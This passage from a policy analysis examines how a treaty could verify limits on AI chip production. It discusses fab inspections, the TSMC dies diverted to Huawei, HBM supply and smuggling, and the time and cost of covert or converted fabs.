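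The count works only if the boxes stay where they are. Under the stricter nuclear agreements known as Additional Protocols, inspectors can demand access to a declared site with two hours' notice, compared with 24 hours before. An overhead track could probably clear 60 boxes out of a cleanroom in much less than two hours. Resident inspectors would need no notice, and there are few enough advanced fabs to make them realistic. Twelve at each of two dozen fabs would be 288 people, roughly as many inspectors as the IAEA has worldwide.

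Cameras would monitor the fab when inspectors are absent. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections. In a fab, the most useful camera positions are the station where blank wafers enter, the mask store, the test floor, the scrap room and the exits. Cameras there would not reveal how the fab makes its transistors. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for continuous monitoring of the places where Iran made centrifuges, which are manufactured objects that inspectors can number and count.

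Gate inspections are less useful for chips than they were for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside former missile plants could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the plants or look inside the trucks. This was enough because a missile needs a large truck. The hidden dies in the example weigh 46 kg a month and would fit in a few suitcases. Inspectors at a fab gate would have to check people and parcels as well as trucks, and open some legitimate shipments, since a box of phone wafers is an obvious place to hide AI wafers.

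Staff are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. These methods would probably work better against extra wafers than against good chips falsely reported as scrap, because hundreds of people handle each wafer lot during its three months in the fab, but a few who control the test software and the scrap room could fake the yield.

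### How dies from TSMC reached Huawei

None of these counts would have caught the largest known diversion of AI dies, because no wafer was missing. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American sanctions took effect. In 2023 and 2024 Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered wafers from TSMC as if for its own products. The dies went into Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm outside the supply chain, took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. Li reported in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC notified the US Department of Commerce and said it had promptly alerted the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for something resembling the Huawei processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied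 any link to Huawei.

Estimates of the quantity grew for almost a year. Patel and colleagues first wrote of thousands of wafers and called the volume relatively low. Government officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies. By September 2025 Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party now says nearly 3 million. In a letter, the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, values the wafers at roughly $500 million, a figure he takes from SemiAnalysis (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

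The figures are consistent with each other. At about $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which hold 4 million dies of this size. Getting 2.9 million working dies would require a 73% yield, which is plausible for a process TSMC had been running for five years. But the price is a rough industry figure, and several of the estimates originate from SemiAnalysis.

If Huawei put all 2.9 million dies into 910Cs and three-quarters survived packaging, as CSIS's sources estimate, it would get about 1.1 million modules. These would equal 650,000 to 840,000 H100s, depending on whether the comparison uses measured or paper performance. A secret line making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would need more than six years to match that. Huawei was also still using the dies long after the diversion was discovered. Patel and colleagues call the stock a "die bank", without which Huawei's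 AI chip output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower, and in September 2025 they expected it to run out within nine months. Inspectors who find a diversion late may therefore stop the supply without recovering the chips.

In August 2026 TSMC still faced a possible $1 billion penalty, and it had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to have network switches made at TSMC, and that it got a data center processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process. They don't publish proof of either claim.

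A treaty can't rely on the kind of luck that exposed Sophgo. TechInsights could take apart an Ascend because Huawei sold it, but a state with a secret data center wouldn't sell its chips. Two other checks would have had a better chance of catching Sophgo. TSMC could have compared Sophgo's layout with the design it still had on file for the original Ascend 910, which it manufactured before the sanctions. Under the chip tracking in the MIRI draft, Sophgo would also have had to show inspectors about a million modules that it didn't have.

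### Making fabs check their customers

The United States responded by making fabs responsible for knowing who their customers are. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, a fab or packaging company that exports a chip made at the 14/16 nm generation or below must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip and needs a license, unless one of several exceptions applies. Fabs must also file quarterly reports and vetting forms for some of the chip designers they serve.

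Some AI chips could qualify for the exceptions. According to the House committee, a Chinese designer that the US government had not yet approved could still use these processes if its chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if it had no HBM and stayed below other transistor limits. Nvidia's V100 would fall well under the 30 billion limit.

The rule also lost part of its legal basis within months. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, explained in a July letter that the rule contains no license requirement of its own. It relied on the one in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025. Warren concluded that fabs could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries. Moolenaar, a Republican, saw the same ambiguity but wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other fabs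 had kept following the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It also leaves fabs and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country subject to license requirements for advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the change affects designers who are not "approved" or "authorized".

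A treaty could adopt the same presumption and count any large die on an advanced process as an AI chip until the customer showed otherwise. But customer checks work only if the fab wants to find out what the chip is, so they would help at TSMC but not at a fab whose government had placed the order.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the production record

Dishonest fabs and employees can also change old records. In 2026 the blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposed a cheap protection against this, based on the identifier that modern processors usually carry. The fab writes the identifier by blowing fuses in the die during wafer test. It typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. A cheater can garble it by blowing more fuses,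 but can't restore a blown fuse without removing the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam.

TSMC almost certainly keeps a list of these identifiers, and the proposal is for it to publish a fingerprint of that list. A hash function turns any data into a short string that changes completely if the data changes at all. The fab would hash each chip's record, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one string remained. It would publish only that final string each time it added a batch. Altering a record later would produce a different final string.

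The structure also lets a fab prove that one entry is on the list without revealing the others. For the 7.56 million candidate dies in the earlier example, an inspector holding one chip would need only 23 other hashes to confirm that it was listed. Lot numbers and positions are easy to guess, so the fab should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could test guesses until one matched.

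The blogger concedes that this shows which chips exist but not where they went, and dismisses the idea of a false original list as contrived. That is reasonable for chips TSMC has already made, but less so for a fab that cheats under a future treaty, since its managers could leave the hidden wafers off the list from the start. The list would still be useful if the fab had to include every wafer and every failed die. If even one hidden chip later turned up and its identifier was missing from the list or recorded as scrap, that would be strong evidence of a violation.

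### What fabs would refuse to show

Fabs will object that inspectors might steal their secrets, and they have reason to worry. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2 nm process. Investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens. An inspector from a rival country would be a greater risk than an employee.

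Most of the checks described here don't need access to process recipes. Counting boxes, weighing scrap and checking serial numbers don't reveal how a fab etches a transistor, and a glance at a wafer reveals little more than the size of the die, which anyone can measure by buying the chip. Nuclear inspectors similarly check centrifuges and missiles without access to much of the valuable research behind them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) recommends neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing. It also finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

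Yield is harder to protect, because a die count reveals it and both competitors and customers would like to know it. Cryptography could help by letting a fab encode each number x in a commitment, C(x) = gˣhʳ, where g and h are public values and r is a random number that hides x. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. Inspectors could therefore confirm that the number of candidate dies equals the total shipped, stored and crushed without learning any of the four figures. They would still have to check some of the physical stock, because otherwise the fab could commit to false numbers that add up.

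Legal exposure may be a bigger obstacle to inspecting SMIC's fabs than trade secrets. CSIS considers SMIC's 7 nm production with American equipment already illegal under US law, so a full inspection would give the US government a record of violations on each machine. China would probably insist that inspectors keep their findings from US export-control officials, and the United States would have to agree before inspections could begin.

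## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

A hidden fab that makes working processor dies can't supply a data center without HBM, and making and attaching that memory takes different machines, suppliers and skills from making the dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China's SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000–300,000. In that year's trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM but did not ask for scanners.

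### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Memory makers print DRAM with immersion scanners, and the leading makers also use EUV for some layers. A hidden memory line would need its own scanner, but the steps that turn DRAM into HBM don't need fine lithography.

A plasma etcher drills thousands of holes into each die, roughly 5 micrometers wide and 50 deep. The maker lines the holes with an insulator and fills them with copper. The holes stop partway through the wafer, which is about 775 micrometers thick, so the maker glues the wafer face down on a carrier and grinds away the back until the ends of the copper appear. This leaves the silicon about half as thick as a sheet of office paper.

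The maker then adds solder bumps, cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or more of them on a base die, which passes signals to and from the processor. In the most common method, a machine bonds each die to the one below with heat and pressure. SK Hynix instead melts the solder in the whole stack at once.

Small failure rates compound when dies are stacked. If each joint works with probability b, a stack with n joints works with probability bⁿ. At 99% per joint, 92% of eight-die stacks work. At 95%, only 66% do, and each failure usually wastes several good dies.

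The finished stacks then go to packaging. Each stack in an H100 has 1,024 data lines, so the chip's five working stacks need 5,120, far more than a circuit board can fit in so small a space. CoWoS therefore connects the stacks to the processor through an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging can't make connections dense enough for modern AI chips.

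The interposer is not difficult to print. AMD's first graphics card with HBM, released in 2015, used an interposer made on a 65 nm process, so a legacy fab could make one today. It is harder to place the parts accurately and keep a large, thin module from warping as it heats and cools.

### Why the memory line may be the larger one

The H100 has room for six stacks, and Nvidia uses five. Each stack has eight memory dies of 2 gigabytes, so making 100,000 H100s a year takes 4 million memory dies. By the formula used earlier for processor dies, a 300 mm wafer holds about 579 dies of 110 mm². The memory dies therefore need about 6,900 wafers a year before any losses, and the base dies need about 900 more. If the memory die measured 11 by 11 mm, the memory dies would need about a tenth more wafers.

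These figures are more than four times the number of processor wafers that the same H100s would need without losses. The ratio after losses depends on each line's yield. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts the yield of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, at 20–30% for its newest HBM, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Those yields could be for single dies or finished stacks. If they are for dies, stacking would add further losses.

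| | 100,000 H100s | 130,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks per module | 5 | 8 |
| Memory dies a year | 4.0 million | 8.3 million |
| Memory wafers a month, no losses | 580 | 1,200 |
| Memory wafers a month at 70% yield | 820 | 1,700 |
| Memory wafers a month at 25% yield | 2,300 | 4,800 |
| Processor wafers a month | 300 | 1,400 |

*Both columns give about 100,000 H100-equivalents on paper. The figures leave out base dies and packaging losses. The processor rows assume yields of 44% and 20%.*

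A state that built everything in secret would need a memory line several times larger than its processor line, unless its memory yields matched SK Hynix's. The two lines could share some machines, but DRAM has its own process, with capacitors that logic chips lack.

The 2,300 wafers in the table would be easy to miss at a large memory maker. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post and a weak source, puts CXMT at about 290,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, close to Patel and colleagues' figure. The wafers in the table are less than 1% of that, so inspectors would learn little from CXMT's total wafer count and would have to watch the drilling, grinding and bonding, which ordinary DRAM doesn't need.

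Bonding takes few machines. The 500,000 stacks need 4 million joints a year. If each machine had one bonding head, took 20 seconds per joint and ran 6,000 hours a year, four machines would be enough, or about 16 if only a quarter of the stacks worked.

### Who makes HBM in late 2026

SK Hynix still leads in HBM, with 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 33% and Micron with 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Reuters cites. There were more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of the others, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so every new HBM line reduces the capacity available to make memory for phones and computers. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

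The shortage helps inspectors in one respect, because legitimate buyers want every stack and a maker would find it hard to explain a large number with no identified buyer. Memory is also now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of the leading designers' component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, so the payments are large enough to show up in company accounts.

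**China's stockpile.** The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, out of some 13 million that China obtained in total. The total is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI models the stockpile as used up by the end of 2026, but this assumes a commercial company that wanted to sell chips. A state planning to cheat could have set some stacks aside. The 130,000 Ascends in the table need about a million stacks, or 8% of what China obtained.

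**Smuggled HBM.** *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), an article in The Next Web, relays The Information's account of how HBM still gets into China. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler designs processors too weak for any data center, and packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix HBM stacks to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops desolder the memory and throw the processors away. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues described a similar scheme that used non-functional chips. They believe that scheme has stopped.

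The newer account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so we can't tell from it how much HBM arrives this way. But a Shenzhen broker said the price of a single unit of HBM3E, the generation most AI chips now use, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The price would hardly have risen so far if smugglers could bring in as much as buyers wanted. Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip.

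Early in 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that CXMT had not mass-produced HBM and that China had virtually no domestic supply. That is changing. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had started making HBM3E in small quantities. In October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months, though in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. A Tom's Hardware headline suggests mass production in 2027.

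**Other Chinese makers.** Epoch AI counts XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, as a second domestic supplier. The flash memory maker YMTC is reportedly developing HBM too, according to Borecraft. Huawei plans to present its own HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that nobody has established how close the design is to production.

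*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins of Samsung* (Faisal, 2026) describes five layers joined by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding, in which a machine presses whole wafers together so that copper meets copper without solder. This method needs none of the machines that place dies one at a time, so inspectors relying on a register of those machines would miss it. However, the maker can't remove bad dies before stacking. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, only about a third of the five-layer stacks would (0.8⁵), unless spare circuits made some of the rest usable.

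**Bonding tools.** Hanmi in South Korea is a leading maker of bonders for HBM, and ASMPT in Singapore and Besi in the Netherlands also sell advanced ones. Export rules restrict the newest models, but Patel and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle because an HBM maker can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost. They think the drilling tools are more critical, and report that CXMT could still buy the best ones from Japanese suppliers.

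Chinese packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, are building their own capacity to drill and stack CXMT's wafers, work that South Korean memory makers do in-house. An inspector in China would have to follow the wafers to several companies, and any one of them might do the stacking for an undeclared customer.

### Checking processor counts against memory and packaging

The most useful feature of HBM for a treaty is that it gives inspectors another count of the same chips, from different companies. If a country declares P modules with s stacks each, and a share y of packaging attempts succeed, its packaging plants should have used

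K = P × s / y

stacks. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and a packaging yield of 95%. It should have used 5.26 million stacks. If the memory makers' records show 5.79 million, the extra stacks are enough for 100,000 more modules.

The packaging plant could explain the difference by claiming a lower yield, which for 5.79 million stacks would have to be about 86% instead of 95%. But each failure should leave a ruined module containing a processor and five stacks. Inspectors could ask to see the roughly 158,000 ruined modules the plant claimed, and about 100,000 of them wouldn't exist.

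The Epoch AI methodology for AI chip components attempts a version of this calculation from public data. It estimates how many chips each designer sold, works out the wafers, memory and packaging they needed, and compares the result with the world's supply of each. Because components are made before the chip is sold, it assumes that the processor's wafer was finished about ten weeks before the sale, and that memory and packaging work took place about eight weeks before. For a company growing 15% a quarter, ignoring the eight-week lag would have put the comparison off by about 9%.

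Epoch AI's estimates are good enough to describe the industry but too rough to detect cheating. Its figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4–13% above those of SemiAnalysis. HBM makers don't publish stack counts, so Epoch AI had to measure memory in dollars. Unsold stock adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, the H100's successor, at the end of 2025, which is several times what a hidden production line would aim to make in a year. Inspectors would need the companies' own shipping records and a physical count of the stock.

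Packaging capacity is a weaker check because it only sets an upper limit. An interposer with room for an H100's processor and six memory stacks covers at least 1,474 mm², so a wafer holds about 30. The 100,000 modules would take about 280 interposer wafers a month. Epoch AI expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 13,000–16,000 three years earlier. A hidden order would use about 0.3% of the 2026 capacity. CNAS reports that this packaging capacity, once the tightest constraint on AI chips, has become easier to get.

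Comparing counts works best when the companies are in different countries. To hide an H100 today, TSMC in Taiwan and a memory maker in South Korea or the United States would both have to falsify their records in matching ways. If SMIC made the die, CXMT made the memory and JCET packaged them together, the Chinese government could instruct all three to do this. The treaty body would then also have to apply the wafer accounting described for logic fabs to the memory and packaging plants.

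For now, the shortage of Chinese-made HBM makes hidden production easier to detect. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC will together make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of Huawei's new chip that uses HBM, at 96 gigabytes per chip. A hidden supply of 100,000 H100s would take a third of that memory. If the state made 950DTs instead, it would need 200,000 of them, which would take five-sixths of the year's domestic HBM output. Huawei and its rivals would notice the loss. By comparison, the hidden processor wafers were between 3% and 9% of China's advanced capacity.

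Estimates of China's HBM output vary widely, though. Patel and colleagues forecast 2 million stacks for 2026, while AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives 7 million. AI Frontiers calls them dies, but its conversion into 600,000 AI chips only works if they are stacks. At 16 gigabytes a stack, AI Frontiers' figure is about five times Epoch AI's, and the H100s would need only 7% of that memory. The lower estimates fit better with the news that CXMT was just starting limited HBM3E production in late 2026.

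### Making AI chips without HBM or CoWoS

A cheater who can't get HBM could design around it. Huawei already has. Its Ascend 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but probably uses a cheaper memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power kind found in phones. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of them in 2026, half of all the Ascends that Huawei will make. At half an H100 each, they come to about 375,000 H100-equivalents. **An inspector who counted only HBM stacks would miss all of them.**

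The performance cost depends on the work. When a model writes text, it has to read its parameters from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the number of tokens per second for one user is at most

r = B / M

where B is the memory bandwidth and M is the amount of data the model reads each time. If M is 50 gigabytes, an H100 with 3.35 terabytes a second can manage 67 tokens a second, a 950DT 80, and a 950PR only 32. The 950PR is therefore about 40% as fast as the same chip with HBM. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for serving leading models at scale, or for the modern training methods in which a model generates large numbers of trial answers.

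Reading a prompt requires less memory bandwidth because the chip does more arithmetic on each byte it fetches. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) finds that training depends more on raw computing speed, while running a trained model often depends on memory.

A weak processor also needs less memory bandwidth to keep it busy. The 950PR is slower than the H100, but it has nearly as much memory bandwidth relative to its speed, about 1.6 bytes for every thousand 8-bit operations it can perform, compared with 1.7 for the H100. A state whose processors are already behind may therefore lose fairly little training performance by giving up HBM.

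A determined developer can train a large model on chips with limited memory capacity. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 domestic chips, each with less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. Meituan named memory as its main bottleneck, and its engineers spread the model over more chips and divided the work among them in six ways. Cunningham infers that the chips were similar to Huawei's 910B, which has HBM, so the case provides little evidence about the effects of low memory bandwidth.

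The memory for such chips would be nearly impossible to track. The 200,000 950PRs needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would contain 25.6 million gigabytes of memory, about as much as 2 million phones with 12 gigabytes each.

A hidden fab could also put the memory on the processor die. On-chip memory, called SRAM, is extremely fast, and Cerebras, an American company, sells a processor nearly as big as a whole wafer with 44 gigabytes of it. But SRAM uses six transistors for each bit. At 7 nm one bit takes about 0.027 square micrometers, so the 80 gigabytes in an H100 would cover about 17,000 mm², or 21 dies the size of the H100's, before any wiring. The fab would therefore need more than 20 times as many processor wafers. A state could accept much less memory if it only wanted to run a small model quickly, but training a large one would take too many wafers to be practical.

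A state could also recover HBM from other products. At the smugglers' price, the 500,000 stacks for 100,000 H100s would cost about $2 billion, plus the cost of replacing the many that crack or warp during removal. That is expensive, but a government could afford it. The bare stacks would weigh under 100 kg. A treaty could close the decoy route by tracking each stack from the memory maker onward, whatever processor it is attached to, and by requiring owners who scrap AI chips to destroy the memory as well.

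A chip can't use standard HBM without an interposer or something like it, so a state using older packaging that lacked one would have to use ordinary memory. With an early, smaller interposer, it could attach a few stacks, as on the 2015 AMD card, which had four. Small modules would need more links between them, but a state that had both HBM and a legacy fab would probably accept that.

| Way around | What it costs | What inspectors might see |
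|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | Text generation at about 40% of the speed with HBM, and probably less of a loss in training | Almost nothing in memory sales |
| On-chip memory | Over 20 times the processor wafers for the same capacity | A much larger logic fab |
| Recovered HBM | About $2 billion a year, plus breakages | Stacks that no declared AI chip accounts for |
| Smaller, older interposers | Fewer stacks per module and more links between modules | Interposer work at a legacy fab |

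Using ordinary memory is the most serious of these, and some draft definitions of AI chips make it easier. The notes to a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggest recognizing AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits, "among other factors". If negotiators required HBM, a 950PR would not count as an AI chip. The US rule for fabs has a similar exception for some chips without HBM. It would be safer to define AI chips by what the processor can compute.

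### How long the checkpoint will last

Koopmanschap and Barten base the tracking of new chips partly on the premise that only three firms make HBM. CXMT now makes it too, but in volumes still too small to matter much.

The share of China's HBM output needed for a hidden chip program could soon shrink. Borecraft reports that CXMT wants to move about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM. At a 25% yield, this would give about 13 million stacks a year, as many as China's whole stockpile of foreign HBM. The 500,000 stacks needed for 100,000 hidden H100s would then be 4% of output. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will use 73 times as much HBM as China can make in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Nvidia's use didn't grow, the hidden share would fall from a third in 2026 to about 5% in 2028.

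CXMT may miss these targets. Its engineers still have to triple their yield to match SK Hynix's, and stricter controls on drilling tools could slow them. But a cheater can make up for a lower yield by using more wafers, and CXMT has plenty.

Scarce memory will probably limit undeclared Chinese AI chip production only until about 2028, and only for chips that use HBM. After that, the count would depend on inspectors inside CXMT, XMC and the packaging companies. They should arrive before output grows, for the same reason as at the scanner makers, and their first job would be to find out how many of the 13 million foreign stacks are left.

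## How long a secret or converted fab would take and what it would cost

If a memory shortage limits hidden production in China only until about 2028, the time needed to build a secret fab matters more than the shortage. The target is still 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state that already had an advanced fab and didn't mind being seen could probably make that many in six to nine months. A state that had to build a hidden fab would need roughly five to seven years, even if it had the foreign machines.

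These ranges are based on the records of commercial fabs and on guesses about the effects of secrecy. The guesses are less reliable because nobody has published the history of a secret fab.

### What commercial fabs have taken

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has the broadest record, covering roughly 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. The American average was 736 days, or about 24 months, according to TrendForce.

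Fab builder Exyte estimates that a fab takes 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and about 20 in Taiwan, including permits and design, Semiconductor Digest reports. Permits probably explain most of the 14-month gap between the two American figures. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a presidential advisory council's finding that they take 12–18 months for large fabs. American builders also don't work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. A secret state project could ignore permits and build day and night, so Taiwan's 20 months is the better guide to how long it would take.

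A fab needs time to reach high output after it starts production. TSMC broke ground on its 5 nm fab in Tainan in January 2018 and reached volume production in the second quarter of 2020, which is about as fast as anyone has done it. In Arizona, TSMC began installing machines in December 2022 and needed about two years to reach volume production, even though it was already running the same process in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was still increasing its output in July 2026. The next Arizona fab should be quicker. Chen expects its machines to arrive in the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

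Huawei's plant in Guanlan is a closer match for a cheating state, because Huawei had to learn to run a fab while the United States tried to stop it. The plant took four years or more from the start of construction to full operation. Lack of money does not explain how long it took. Huawei's fab network bought almost no foreign tools in 2022, but it spent $7.3 billion in 2024, which Patel and colleagues estimate was 27% more than in 2023. That implies spending of nearly $6 billion in 2023.

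### Why a small line learns slowly

Once the machines run, engineers still have to find out what is killing the dies. They change a step on some wafers, compare those wafers with the others and keep the change if it helps. Suppose a change would cut fatal defects by 10%, while defect counts typically vary by 30% from wafer to wafer. With the error rates used for wafer accounting, each of the two groups needs

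n = 2 × (3.3 × 30 / 10)² ≈ 196 wafers

or about 390 altogether. A fab that starts 45,000 wafers a month could run more than a hundred of these tests a month. A line of 1,700 could run four, if every wafer took part in a test, and a line of 300 couldn't complete one.

A learning curve gives a rough idea of the delay. Defects tend to fall by a similar percentage each time a fab doubles the total number of wafers it has processed:

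D = D₁ × (w/w₁)^(−b)

where D is the defect density after w wafers, D₁ is the density after the first w₁ wafers, and b sets the speed of learning. If each doubling removes 15% of the defects, b is 0.23. Take a line that has processed 1,000 wafers and has 0.5 fatal defects per square centimeter. To reach 0.24, the density that would explain a 20% yield for the Ascend 910C, it has to process about 22,000 wafers. A 1,700-wafer line would need a year for this and a 300-wafer line nearly six. The result is very sensitive to the 15%, which is an assumption. At 10% per doubling, the 1,700-wafer line would need nearly six years too.

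A secret line would also have to be built without outside help. TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab in 2023 and blamed a shortage of workers skilled at installing equipment, even though it could call on its suppliers' engineers. A large fab described in Semiconductor Digest has 2,000 tools in 40,000 m² of cleanroom, and each tool has an average of 50 connections to gas, water, power and other services. At the same density, a hidden 3,000 m² cleanroom would hold about 150 tools with 7,500 connections.

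The best way for a state to avoid slow learning in a secret line is to improve its process in a declared fab that makes phone chips, then copy the finished recipe. Intel has long done this openly between its own fabs, under the name "Copy Exactly". Copying works best with identical machines, so a line with Chinese scanners could copy less from a fab that uses ASML's. If engineers move between the two sites, the secret line's volume is a poor guide to how high its yield can get.

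### Four routes to 100,000 H100-equivalents

The table gives the months each stage adds, excluding time that overlaps with other stages. It assumes a state that already has a 7 nm-class recipe, as China does through SMIC.

| Stage | New secret fab, foreign machines | New secret fab, Chinese machines | Converted legacy fab | Open fab after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 12–20 | 12–20 | 0–6 | 0 |
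| Getting and installing machines | 6–12 | 12–36 | 6–12 | 0 |
| Process development | 12–18 | 18–30 | 6–12 | 0–3 (new masks) |
| Yield learning | 12–18 | 18–30 | 6–12 | 0 |
| First wafers and packaging | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Making 100,000 H100-equivalents | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5–7 years** | **6–11 years** | **3–5 years** | **6–9 months** |
| **Rough cost before production** | **$2–4 billion** | **$2–5 billion** | **$1–3 billion** | **Almost nothing** |

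The estimate of 5–7 years for a new secret fab with foreign machines assumes that the state has already put aside one or two immersion scanners that inspectors don't know about. If it has to acquire them through front companies after deciding to cheat, getting them could easily take longer than building the fab. Inspectors would need much less than 5–7 years to get started, since Scher and Thiergart think that inspection and continuous monitoring of known fabs could be ready in less than a year.

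**A new secret fab with Chinese machines.** The wide range reflects uncertainty about the scanners. At the short end, a scanner from Aishengna's first batches would be good enough for 7 nm-class work within a year. At the long end, the state would wait three years for a usable scanner and then take longer to adapt a recipe that SMIC developed on ASML's equipment.

Converting a legacy fab is the fastest covert route, because the cleanroom, utilities and staff are already in place. The owner still has to add a scanner and some finer etching, deposition and inspection tools, which may mean removing older machines and stiffening part of the floor. The owner could then run test wafers among ordinary production.

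The time for conversion depends heavily on the process recipe. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019. Its first 7 nm-class chips, simple ones for mining Bitcoin, were on sale by 2021, but it did not make a phone processor in volume until 2023. Liang Mong-song, SMIC's co-chief executive, wrote in a December 2020 resignation letter (he later stayed) that around 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 nm to 7 nm in a little over three years. Converting a legacy fab without access to such a recipe should therefore take two or three years longer. Hua Hong's license from SMIC shows how a government can spare a second company that work.

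A state that accepted 14 nm chips could skip most of these stages, since SMIC already makes them. It would still need an AI chip designed for that node. Grunewald and Phenicie list the special software and licensed design blocks this requires. A new design commonly takes a year or two, but satellites would not detect the work because it is done in offices.

After withdrawal, a state could openly convert a known fab to AI chips. If the fab has been making phone processors, its machines and staff are ready, and a state that kept an old Ascend design and its masks could start immediately. The first chips would take three months in the fab and about ten weeks for packaging and testing. By the 910C calculation, 20,000 wafer starts a month, close to the low estimate of China's advanced capacity, would produce about 98,000 H100-equivalents a month. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 wafer starts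 a month, two weeks of production would reach the target.

Memory supply would limit undeclared AI chip production in the near future. China's expected 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is enough for Ascend 950DTs equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, so the state would use ten months of that output unless it had a stockpile or accepted ordinary memory.

The MIRI draft lets its council cap production to lengthen breakout time, but with advanced capacity of 5,000 wafers a month, the total would rise only from six months to nine, because reaching the target would take four months instead of one. Sealing the fab would add more time, because the owner would have to requalify every machine before restarting the line. The worst case for other members is a state that secretly starts making AI wafers in the fab before it announces its withdrawal. They could then have only the ten weeks of packaging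 as warning, which is a good reason to keep inspectors on site permanently.

### What a hidden fab would cost

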